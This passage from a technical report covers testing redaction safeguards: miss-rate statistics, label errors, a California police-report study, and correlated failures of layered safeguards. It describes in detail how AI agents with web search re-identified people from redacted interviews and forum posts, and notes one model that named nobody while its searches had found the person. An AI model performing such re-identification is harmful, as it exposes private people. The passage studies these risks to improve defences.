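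Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. This is the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, and any statistics package will compute it. When misses are rare, the answer is close to a constant divided by n:

| Misses found | Upper limit | Cases needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 30,000 |
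| 1 | 4.74 / n | 47,400 |
| 3 | 7.75 / n | 77,500 |
| 10 | 16.96 / n | 169,600 |

The Greek test of Morpheus found complete patient-linked values in 3 of 500 notes, or 0.6%. The upper limit on that rate is about 1.5%, so 15,000 of a million similar notes could contain such values, compared with 6,000 at the observed rate. Burkin's high-recall configuration missed 10 of 889 identifiers, or 1.1%, with an upper limit of about 1.9%.

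Many evaluations estimate the uncertainty in a miss rate with a bell-curve approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed miss rate and n is the number of test cases. If the test finds no misses, this formula gives a standard error of zero and a range from 0% to 0%, however small the test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the approximation for test sets of fewer than a few hundred cases. When misses are rare, it can fail on much larger sets too, because its accuracy depends on the number of misses.

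### Misses that come in groups

Identifiers in the same document are not independent cases. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that missed the name Isaac 10 times out of 56 in a single tutoring dialogue. Those ten misses are weaker evidence of the model's general miss rate than ten misses spread across ten dialogues would be.

Statisticians measure this kind of similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 when cases in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always share the same outcome. With m cases per group, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

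design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 16 identifiers per note and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.5, so the tester needs 75,000 identifiers instead of 30,000, or about 4,700 notes. If ρ were 1, each note would count as one case, and the tester would need 30,000 notes containing 480,000 identifiers. The formula is based on the variance of an average, so it is only approximate for a test with no misses.

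Nobody seems to have established a typical ρ for redaction errors. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0.00 and 0.20, but it concerns trials on groups of students. We can't estimate ρ from a test that found no misses either, because there are no misses to compare.

Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. Suppose a test set has 10,000 identifiers from each of three hospitals, and ρ within a hospital is 0.01. The design effect is about 101, so the 30,000 identifiers give about as much information as 300 independent ones. If the model missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate for hospitals in general would be about 1%, a hundred times higher than the simple rule gives.

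*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines this problem in tests of language models, which often draw their questions from only two to ten sources. With so few sources, the usual corrections for clustering give standard errors that are too small. The paper therefore estimates the variation between sources from earlier results on other test sets. A hospital could do something similar with published results from other hospitals, if the models and notes were reasonably alike.

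Testers can avoid clustering within notes by counting each note as one case. Finding no remaining identifiers in about 3,000 notes would support a claim that fewer than 1 note in 1,000 keeps an identifier. Notes by the same author or on the same template would still be correlated.

### Errors in the reference labels

The calculations so far assume that the test set labels every identifier correctly. Hellemans and colleagues had two annotators label hospital notes, and each overlooked more than 1% of the identifying text. If a test set contains 30,000 identifiers and 1% of them are unlabelled, a model could miss all 300 unlabelled identifiers and still get a perfect score, although its true miss rate would be 1%.

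Labeling errors can also make the miss rate look too high. If an annotator marks a drug name as a surname, a model that correctly leaves it alone appears to miss an identifier. At a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 30,000 identifiers would have about three real misses, and a few dozen such labels would far outnumber them. Someone therefore has to check every apparent miss by hand.

Two annotators who work separately can estimate how many identifiers they both overlooked. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces it to Petersen, who estimated numbers of migrating fish in 1896, and Lincoln, who counted waterfowl in 1930. Suppose the first annotator finds 95 identifiers and the second finds 94, with 90 in common. The second annotator caught 90 of the first one's 95, or 94.7%. If the second annotator caught the same share of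 all identifiers, the total is 94 / 0.947:

estimated total = 95 × 94 / 90 = 99.2

Together they found 99 different identifiers (95 + 94 − 90), so the estimate suggests that they missed almost nothing.

This assumes that the two annotators miss identifiers independently, but people tend to overlook the same ones. Suppose 88 identifiers were obvious and both annotators found all of them. Another 21 were difficult, such as nicknames in lower case. The first annotator found seven of these and the second found six, with two in common, which is the overlap expected by chance. The totals are again 95 for the first annotator, 94 for the second and 90 found by both, but there are 109 identifiers, and neither annotator found ten of them.

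Applying the formula to the difficult identifiers separately gives 7 × 6 / 2 = 21, the correct number. But an estimate based on an overlap of two is very uncertain, and this approach requires knowing in advance which identifiers are difficult. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture–recapture to deaths in Gaza, uses details about the people on each list to adjust for such differences. No adjustment can count a kind of identifier that neither annotator ever recognises.

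The overestimate of recall grows when the tested model helps to make the labels. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 identifiers and the labels include 900 of them. The model catches 855 of those and 60 of the other 100, so its measured recall is 95.0%. Reviewers then check everything the model flagged and add the 60 to the labels. Measured recall rises to 915/960, or 95.3%, while true recall is still 91.5%. The reviewers never check the 40 identifiers that both the original labels and the model missed.

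De Bourcy and colleagues corrected Privacy Filter's main benchmark in this way. The model and its test are also connected through OpenAI's GPT-5 family: a model from that family labelled some of Privacy Filter's training data, and GPT-5.4 judged the disputed test labels. If models in that family tend to overlook some kind of identifier, both the training labels and the reviewed test labels could miss it. A simple remedy is to have people label a random part of the test set from scratch, without seeing any model's output.

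### What counts as a catch

Measured recall also depends on how much of an identifier the model has to mask. Suppose the correct label is "Marta Lindqvist":

| Text the model masks | Any overlap | Share of words | Exact match | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marta" | caught | 50% | missed | missed |
| "Mrs Marta Lindqvist" | caught | 100% | missed | caught |

Overlap scoring accepts the first result even though the surname is still visible. Exact matching rejects the second even though it hides the whole name. For a safeguard, the most sensible rule is to require full coverage and count the extra words removed separately.

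Zhang and colleagues' system removes personal details from mathematics tutoring dialogues. Small models and rules propose possible identifiers, and a larger model, Google's Gemma 31B, decides which to redact. The researchers counted any overlap with a labeled identifier as a catch, so that a model would not lose credit for marking "Smith" where the label was "Mr. Smith". To measure how much this rule had inflated their results, they rechecked every catch to see whether any part of the identifier remained.

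The study's own system covered the whole identifier in all 12,806 of its matched redactions. Presidio left part of the identifier visible in 1.7% of its matches, and spaCy, another widely used language tool, did so in 2.0%. Nearly all of these leftovers were titles such as "Mr." or fragments of web addresses. The one serious case was a telephone number from which spaCy removed "555" and left "987-6543". Overlap scoring therefore did little harm in this study, but the audit was needed to show this.

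Partial masking is probably a bigger problem for passwords and software keys. De Bourcy and colleagues measured Privacy Filter's F1 score on them as 0.842 for individual tokens and 0.617 for whole spans. Some of the difference comes from harmless disagreements about where a span begins or ends, but the two scores don't distinguish these from passwords left partly exposed. *ASIRF* (2026) compares a competing redaction system with Privacy Filter using approximate token overlap. This measure treats both systems alike, but it doesn't show how many values either one left partly readable.

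### From test data to live data

An upper limit on the miss rate applies only to text like the test sample. Uppala measured Privacy Filter's recall at 84.9% on one set of synthetic personal data and 70.4% on another. With 2,000 examples in each set, the sampling error is roughly two percentage points either way, so a confidence interval from the first set would have excluded the second result. Zhang and colleagues' system caught 97.8% of identifiers in ordinary dialogues from one tutoring company, but 89.2% in dialogues chosen because they contained both real students' names and the names of characters in mathematics problems.

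Instead of enlarging its test set, an organisation can draw a random sample of the documents it has released and have people search them for details the software should have removed. This is quicker than building a test set because the readers don't need to label everything the software did remove. It also finds misses caused by new templates, unfamiliar names and faults elsewhere in the system, such as a scanner that cuts off part of a page.

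The readers will miss some leftovers too. If they notice a share s of the documents that still contain an identifier, the rule of three becomes 3 / (n × s). If s is 80%, 3,000 apparently clean documents support a limit of 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. An organisation can estimate s by planting fake identifiers in some of the documents, although obvious fakes would inflate the estimate. It can also give the same documents to two readers and record which leftovers both found, for use in a capture–recapture estimate. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) analyses this arrangement for inspectors who overlook defects.

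Each estimate applies only to the version of the safeguard that was tested, so a change to the model, the instructions or the document format requires a new sample.

### Race-blind charging in California

A recent study of police reports involves most of these problems. In 2022, California passed a law requiring prosecutors to make an initial charging decision without knowing the race of the people involved. They must first read a version of the police narrative that hides names, explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, and descriptions of skin colour. The state encouraged offices to use AI for this redaction and suggested that they check the software on "a representative set of documents" and monitor it over time, but it did not set a maximum miss rate.

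In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a free program they had developed. At least half of California's prosecutors' offices use it, and it supported 119,030 race-blind reviews in 2025. The program extracts the text of a police report, then uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out the narrative and replace the sensitive details with placeholders such as "[Victim 1]". It also hides locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye colour, although the law does not require this.

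The researchers filed 819 public records requests and received 4,879 police reports from 42 states. For the main test, they dropped narratives under 250 words, which often contain no names, and reports that a police department had already censored. That left 1,067 reports from 88 jurisdictions. They counted a narrative as a failure if it still contained even one detail that should have been removed.

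Reading all the redacted narratives by hand would have taken too long, so GPT-5.5 searched them for anything the redaction had missed. Because GPT-5.5 might overlook the same things as GPT-4.1, a person checked 103 documents, and the researchers used the results to correct the estimates statistically.

They also ran other redaction tools on the same narratives, including GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool running on GPT-5.4. The table gives the share of narratives that still contained each kind of detail. Values in brackets are for details a tool was not fully designed to remove.

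| Tool | Name | Race or ethnicity | Physical description | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 97.8% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% | (20.7%) | (20.2%) | (94.8%) |
| Privacy Filter | 66.6% | (25.3%) | (22.6%) | (88.0%) |
| GABRIEL | 22.8% | (25.4%) | (23.0%) | (53.3%) |
| bc1, the 2019 version | 95.5% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 85.1% |
| bc2 before fixes | 11.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 21.6% |
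| bc2 after fixes | 2.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

Privacy Filter left at least one name in two-thirds of the narratives. Its recall for individual names could still be fairly high, because the narratives are long. If a narrative mentions names 20 times, 95% recall gives a 64% chance of a leak under the document formula. Differing definitions may also explain part of the result, since the test counted police officers' names and Privacy Filter looks for private people. The result for bc1 is somewhat unfair because the researchers did not customise it for each police department, as it requires.

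The first version of bc2 left at least one of the four kinds of detail in 30.0% of narratives. The researchers read the failures and found that the model often missed abbreviations such as "W/F" (white female) and foreign-language passages that could suggest someone's ethnicity. They told the model to redact the abbreviations and replace foreign text with a marked English translation. The failure rate fell to 6.7%, or to 3.3% counting only the details that the law covers.

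This is good evidence that the fixes helped, but the final rates are less certain. The researchers found the problems and measured the improvement on the same narratives, which they acknowledge may make the results look too good. A fresh sample would settle the matter. The human check was also small, with only 25 of its 103 documents reaching the 250-word minimum length of narratives in the main test. Even if the person had agreed with GPT-5.5 on all 25, the disagreement rate could still be up to 11% under the rule for zero errors. GPT-5.5 also erred in the other direction by flagging details, such as county names, that bc2 deliberately leaves in.

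Even a perfect score on the 1,067 narratives could not have established a tiny miss rate, because its upper limit would still have been 0.28%, or about 330 leaks in 119,030 cases.

Error reports from live use can reveal new problems, but they give only a minimum for the miss rate and can't replace a random sample. Offices using bc2 in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the cases it processed. The published counts reproduce that figure only when the total includes about 93,000 cases from Los Angeles, for which the tables don't break down failures. Without Los Angeles, the rate is about 1.6%. The rate also differs widely between offices; for example, it was 3.8% in Contra Costa and 0.02% in San Luis Obispo. This gap probably has more to do with how prosecutors noticed and recorded errors than with the software. San Luis Obispo recorded only three failed reviews of any kind in 10,737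 cases.

Walia and colleagues also asked whether perfect redaction would hide a person's race. In 1,445 reports that stated the arrested person's race, they had a language model, Grok 4.3, score clues such as names, neighbourhoods, clothing and jobs. They trained a simple statistical model to predict from these scores whether the person was non-White. To imitate redaction, they left out the clues it would remove. They measured how often the statistical model ranked a non-White person's report above a White person's from the same county, where 50% is no better than guessing.

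The model ranked the pair correctly 82.1% of the time with all the clues, and 70.2% of the time without the clues that the law requires prosecutors to hide. Removing everything that bc2 targets lowered this to 62.7%, compared with 52.9% when the model had only basic facts such as the alleged offence and the county's population. These figures assume that the software misses nothing, so prosecutors would still have clues to a person's race even if its miss rate were zero.

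## Re-identification after the identifiers have been removed

A redaction model can catch every identifier on its list and still leave people identifiable. In the invented home-visit note, for example, the only vet on the island can still be identified. The earlier formula for expected identifications would give zero for that note, because it counts only the identifiers the model was supposed to remove.

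### How facts narrow the candidates

Each fact in a text rules out the people it doesn't fit. Suppose a redacted interview comes from a county with 600,000 adults. The numbers here are invented:

| Fact left in the text | Share of remaining people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the county | | 600,000 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 300,000 |
| Is in her fifties | 1 in 6 | 50,000 |
| Teaches at a secondary school | 1 in 100 | 500 |
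| Grew up in Portugal | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Has twins | 1 in 50 | probably 1 |

The number left is the starting population multiplied by each share in turn. After the fifth row, the speaker and four other women remain. The chance that none of the other four has twins is 0.98^4, or about 92%. If the software had also removed the reference to Portugal, about ten women would fit.

Each share has to be measured among the people still on the list, because facts overlap. If a text has already revealed that someone is pregnant, learning that she is a woman rules out nobody.

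A few ordinary facts can be enough to re-identify someone. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postal code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Over 80 years there are about 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date. If 8,000 people live in one postal area and each combination is equally likely, a given person has about an 87% chance of being the only one there with theirs.

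To identify the one remaining person, a reader still needs an outside source that connects the facts to a name. The details may be scattered across many public pages. Comparing them used to take a skilled person hours, but a language model with web search can do it in minutes.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths in 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 users. They then gave the conversations to an AI agent that could search the web. One user's location and affiliation left a broad set of candidates, which the user's role and research topic narrowed to one field. Clues about publications left a few people, and the timing of events in the chats fitted only one public career history. The agent named a member of the group, and the researchers confirmed the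 identification. They note that such cases show that identification happens, but not how often.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025, the AI developer Anthropic (2025) published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. Its model Claude had interviewed 1,000 people from a range of occupations, 125 scientists, and 125 people in creative jobs for 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic recruited them through crowdwork platforms and says they all consented to the public release of their transcripts.

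According to Ko and colleagues, Anthropic removed names, advisers and publication titles from the scientists' transcripts but left in technical descriptions, working methods and clues to the speaker's role. Claude had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of these interviews to specific publications. One model flagged 24 of the 125 scientists as having discussed a particular published work, such as a paper or dissertation. A second model, with web search, proposed matching publications and rated its confidence in each. It rated a match "very high" for seven interviews. Li compared those transcripts with the publications and confirmed six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

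Li treated a match as confirmed after judging that the methods, findings, timeline and team matched too closely for coincidence, and does not report checking with the participants. A matching paper may identify only a group of authors, not which of them gave the interview. Some matches were to a thesis or dissertation, which has a single author and so identifies the person.

Three later attempts on the same transcripts had broadly similar results. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about past research. Their agent named 11 people, and the researchers rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. Ko and colleagues also confirmed the identities of six scientists but can't tell whether they are the same six Li confirmed. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended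 the search to all 1,250 interviews.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matches judged correct | Share of those searched | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 of 125 scientists | 6 | 25% | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 of 125 scientists | 9 | 27% | 7.2% |
| Ko and colleagues | scientists only | 6 | not given | 4.8% |
| Wen and Li | all 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% |

The 3.4% figure is a better guide to the whole dataset than the 25% figure, which comes from 24 interviews that Li chose because they mentioned published work. The 3.4% is still uncertain because there is no list of true identities to check the 43 matches against.

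The interviews contain statements that people might not want attached to their names. Li found scientists who doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release to suggest taking the dataset down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* includes a spokesperson's statement that the company follows "rigorous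 de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

If the consent form was as clear as Anthropic suggests, the scientists had fair warning. The reply is less convincing for the general workforce, whose interview script promised that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Many people would probably understand that as a promise of anonymity. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses, in line with participants' choices during the session.

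### Matching accounts at scale

Lermen and colleagues also tested whether models can identify people from ordinary online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could check because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each person's posts, and an agent with web search tried to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and it abstained on nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

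Recall, the share of people identified, was 67%, and precision, the share of answers that were right, was 90%. In re-identification, higher recall means worse privacy because more people are identified.

The researchers then ran larger tests in which a program had to find a person's other account in a fixed pool. Models summarised the accounts, narrowed the pool to a shortlist, and either chose a match or abstained. The table gives recall at the confidence threshold where 99% of the answers were right.

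| Test | People sought | Accounts in the pool | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Between a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Between a Reddit user's earlier and later posts, a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third |

The paper elsewhere gives 33.0% for the first test at the same precision and pool size, so a range of a third to almost a half is safer than the single figure. Either result is a large improvement over the 0.1% reached by an older method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix film ratings.

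The film test shows how much the amount of text matters. At 90% precision, the program found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The number of candidates mattered less. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% for a million candidates, though they had no pool that large to test.

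These recall figures probably overstate how often people who are trying to stay anonymous would be re-identified. Someone who linked their forum account to a LinkedIn profile was not hiding, and probably revealed more in other posts too. Splitting one Reddit account in two avoids that problem, but the two halves probably resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles a secret one.

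Lermen and colleagues argue that precision should carry over better than recall, but precision also depends on how many of the people sought are in the pool at all. Let π be that share. Their formula is:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

TPR is the share of people with a match whom the attack identifies correctly, and FMR is the share of those people whom it identifies as someone else. FPIR is the share of people without a match whom it identifies as anyone. A hypothetical attack with a TPR of 50%, an FMR of 0.5% and an FPIR of 1% has a precision of 99% if everyone has a match, 84% if one person in ten does, and 33% if one in 100 does.

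When few people have a match, an attacker can compensate by raising the threshold for accepting one. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, one version of their attack would still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. That would require no more than about one false match per million people without a match. They tested about 5,000 such people, which is far too few to support the estimate. Even if the test had produced no false matches, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 600 per million.

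### Clinical notes without the listed identifiers

Under Safe Harbor, a method in US health-privacy rules, an organisation removes 18 categories of identifier. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Philter to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at New York University's hospital system. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to infer six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the month and year of the note.

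These facts have 5,760 possible combinations, and the attack covered about 17,000 test patients, an average of about three per combination. Someone who knew all six facts could therefore narrow most patients down to a short list of candidates. The model's guesses were much less reliable than knowing the facts, except for sex, which it got right more than 99.7% of the time.

The simulated attacker picks one patient at random from the group that fits the model's guesses. The chance of success is the chance that the group includes the right patient, divided by the size of the group. If the group includes the right patient 20% of the time and has 100 members, the chance of success is 0.2%. Accepting more values for each fact makes the group more likely to include the right patient, but also makes it larger. The highest success rate in the study was 0.34%, or about one patient in 300. An attacker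 who always guessed the most common values would reach 0.0091%.

Several choices lower this estimate. BERT is far weaker than current models, and a real attacker would use other details in the note instead of picking at random. But the simulated attacker also had large advantages, because it could train on labelled notes from the same hospital system and had a complete list of patients with all six facts.

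The 0.34% rate also depends on the size of that list. With ten times as many patients and the same mix of people, each group would be ten times larger and the rate would fall to about 0.034%. Jiang and colleagues apply their rate to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that accepting it would expose more than 800,000 people. That estimate holds only if every attacker starts with a list of roughly 17,000 people that includes the patient.

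The paradox in the title is that the medical content that makes a note useful also carries information about the patient. The researchers tested this by predicting a patient's borough from different versions of the notes, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The diagnosis alone scored 58.6, the note cleaned by Philter 78.4 and the original note 82.8. The diagnosis is therefore a weak predictor by itself and the cleaned note a much stronger one, although some of the cleaned note's signal may come from place names that Philter missed.

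### What sanitised text still reveals

Someone who knows a patient may want to learn more from the patient's record. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who already knows three facts from a person's record, in paraphrased form. The attacker searches the sanitised dataset for the record that best fits those facts. A language model then checks how many of the facts in the original record the attacker could learn from the matched record.

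The researchers used patient descriptions from US medical licensing questions and real conversations with ChatGPT. After Microsoft's commercial redaction tool cleaned the patient descriptions, the attacker found the right record 79% of the time and could recover 74% of the information. With no redaction, the figure was 85%. The three known facts alone revealed about 20%, so most of the 74% came from the released text.

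The 74% includes symptoms and test results, which the tool is supposed to leave in place and which researchers need, so it is not a re-identification rate. The patient descriptions are also exam questions, so they probably contained few names to begin with. The 79% is more informative, but some of the attacker's three facts were details such as laboratory results, which a neighbour would be unlikely to know. When the attacker knew the first three facts in each record, typically age, sex and main complaint, which an acquaintance could plausibly know, the success rate was 62%.

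Stronger methods removed more information but made the data less useful. GPT-4o rewrote the text by repeatedly guessing personal attributes and removing the clues, which left 47% of the information. The researchers also generated artificial records with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what is published. At most about 10% of the information could be recovered from these records. But a model answering the exam questions scored lower with them (42% or less) than with no patient description at all (44%).

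### People with a public record

Most of these experiments involve people who are easy to find online. Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews based on real people, so that they could check the attackers' answers against known identities. These people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their lives. The researchers removed all personal names from the interviews and blocked search results from that forum. The five best attackers each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

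That is about 14 times the 3.4% that Wen and Li found in the real interviews. Part of the gap arises because the search of the real interviews used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. Much of the rest is probably due to differences between the people, since a film director or neurosurgeon with a personal website is far easier to find than a trucking dispatcher or an office assistant. Wen and Li warn against treating their rates as estimates for the general population.

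Selected samples can still show which defences work. Wen and Li took 143 of the interviews that at least one attacker had solved and tried several treatments on them. The table gives the average success of 12 attackers.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names of people, places and organisations with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
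| Removing passages that a specially trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After Presidio had removed identifiers from the interviews, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of them. Attackers often needed only a job, a project and a span of years to identify someone, and Presidio has no category for the ordinary words that describe these. Putting false facts in the text protected people better, although some attackers dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. The false facts also make the text unreliable for research.

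A model can also search patient records for risky details before release. Falis, Gruber and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records* that a language model could find some rare details that might identify a patient, but many of those it flagged posed no real risk. A hospital using such a model would therefore need people to review what it flags, or accept more unnecessary redaction.

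Weak verification is a separate objection, and it can also affect people who never took part. When agents in Wen and Li's tests found the right person in their search results but did not choose them, 81.6% of the errors named a specific wrong person. Had the interviews been real, a stranger might have been blamed for someone else's remarks. Wen and Li withheld the identities behind their 43 matches partly for this reason.

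### Failed attempts and stronger models

A failed re-identification attempt doesn't set an upper limit on the risk, because the next attacker may have a better model or know more. If an attacker fails on 3,000 randomly chosen documents, the rule of three puts that attacker's success rate on similar documents at no more than about 1 in 1,000. A colleague who recognises a story from work could still identify the author. The number of confirmed matches is therefore a lower bound on how many people someone could identify, provided the matches are correct.

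Refusals can make de-identified data look safer than it is. In Lermen and colleagues' test on the scientists, 22 of the 33 attempts ended in a refusal or no answer. Wen and Li also ran their attackers with an instruction to respect privacy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then named nobody, so checking only its final answers would have given a re-identification rate of zero, but its searches had still turned up the right person's name for 62% of the interviews.

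The risk also grows after release, because the text stays the same while models improve. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new, so the comparison exaggerates how fast models improved. When Xin and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o as the model that judges what a record reveals, the information recoverable after commercial redaction rose from 74% to 82%.

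New public information adds to the risk even if models don't improve. Li's seventh "very high" match failed, apparently because the scientist's paper was still under review. Once a journal publishes it, the same search might succeed. Taking information offline later may not help much, because models can retain it from training. Without web search, three models with publicly available weights identified 15% to 28% of the people in Wen and Li's full set. Anyone can run such models on their own hardware, where a company can't enforce its rules against identifying people.

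An organisation that keeps its text in a secure environment can close access if a new model makes re-identification easier. Once it has published the text, it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

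## Correlated errors between safeguards and the systems they protect

An organisation may want a second safeguard to check text before release. If each safeguard misses 2% of identifiers and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.04% (2% × 2%). But models often have correlated errors, which means that they miss the same cases more often than they would by chance.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

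Let A be 1 when the first layer misses a case and 0 when it catches it, and define B in the same way for the second layer. The product AB is 1 only when both layers miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of AB. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how much A and B vary together:

joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + Cov(A, B)

Here p1 and p2 are the two miss rates. The correlation, φ, is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of A and B. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so:

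joint miss rate = p1p2 + φ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

If two layers each miss 2% of identifiers and their errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.0004 + 0.3 × 0.0196, or about 0.63%. This is about 16 times the 0.04% expected if the errors were independent. Among a million identifiers, about 6,280 would get past both layers instead of 400. The second layer still catches 69% of what the first one misses, but that is far below its 98% recall in a separate test.

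A φ of 0.3 is not always moderate, because φ can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the largest possible value when p1 is the smaller rate:

largest φ = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

If one layer misses 2% of cases and the other misses 20%, the correlation between their misses (φ) cannot exceed 0.29. At that value, the weaker layer catches none of the cases the stronger one misses.

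The joint formula also assumes that both layers see the same input and that only one of them needs to catch a problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies the formula to chatbot safeguards and points out that layers usually run in sequence, so the first can change what the second sees. Letting one layer overrule another can be worse than having a single layer. When Burkin let a language model veto its own earlier findings, recall on the development notes fell by 24.6 percentage points, to 71.1%.

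### The beta factor

Engineers who design backup equipment face the same problem, since two pumps from one manufacturer may share a defect and fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats components as a common-cause group if they have a high potential to fail for the same reason. These components usually share a feature such as their manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

The beta factor, a method named after its symbol β and due to Fleming, splits each component's failures into independent ones and ones with a common cause that disables the whole group. β is the share with a common cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default method in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. For two layers with the same small miss rate p:

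joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

In the earlier example, p is 2% and β is 0.3. The common cause makes both layers miss 0.6% of cases, and each layer independently misses another 1.4%. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.006 + 0.014², or 0.62%. This nearly matches the 0.63% from the correlation formula because β and φ are almost equal when two layers have the same small miss rate.

Under this model, a third layer with the same miss rate and β would lower the joint miss rate only from 0.62% to 0.60%, because the common cause defeats that layer too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three language-model agents that vote and notes that the rule for combining their votes is another single point of failure.

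In practice, a common cause may defeat some layers and spare others, so correlations between pairs don't determine how a larger stack will behave. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several 30-component models with the same β for every pair. In the most stressed scenario, the average number of components that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.9 to 15 across the models. An organisation with three safeguards should therefore count the cases that all three miss.

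Engineers often observe too few failures to estimate β directly. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) instead derives it from qualitative design features for digital control systems in nuclear plants. For redaction models, the corresponding features might be the training data, the base model, the instructions and the software that extracts the text. A checklist of these features could help identify a possible common cause, but someone would still have to test how much each one matters.

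### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Looking only at these questions excludes the many cases where accurate models agree because both are right. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, where random choice among three wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

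Having the same developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

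Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy in another way. They start from a measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often independent models of the same accuracy would be:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

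expected agreement = a1a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

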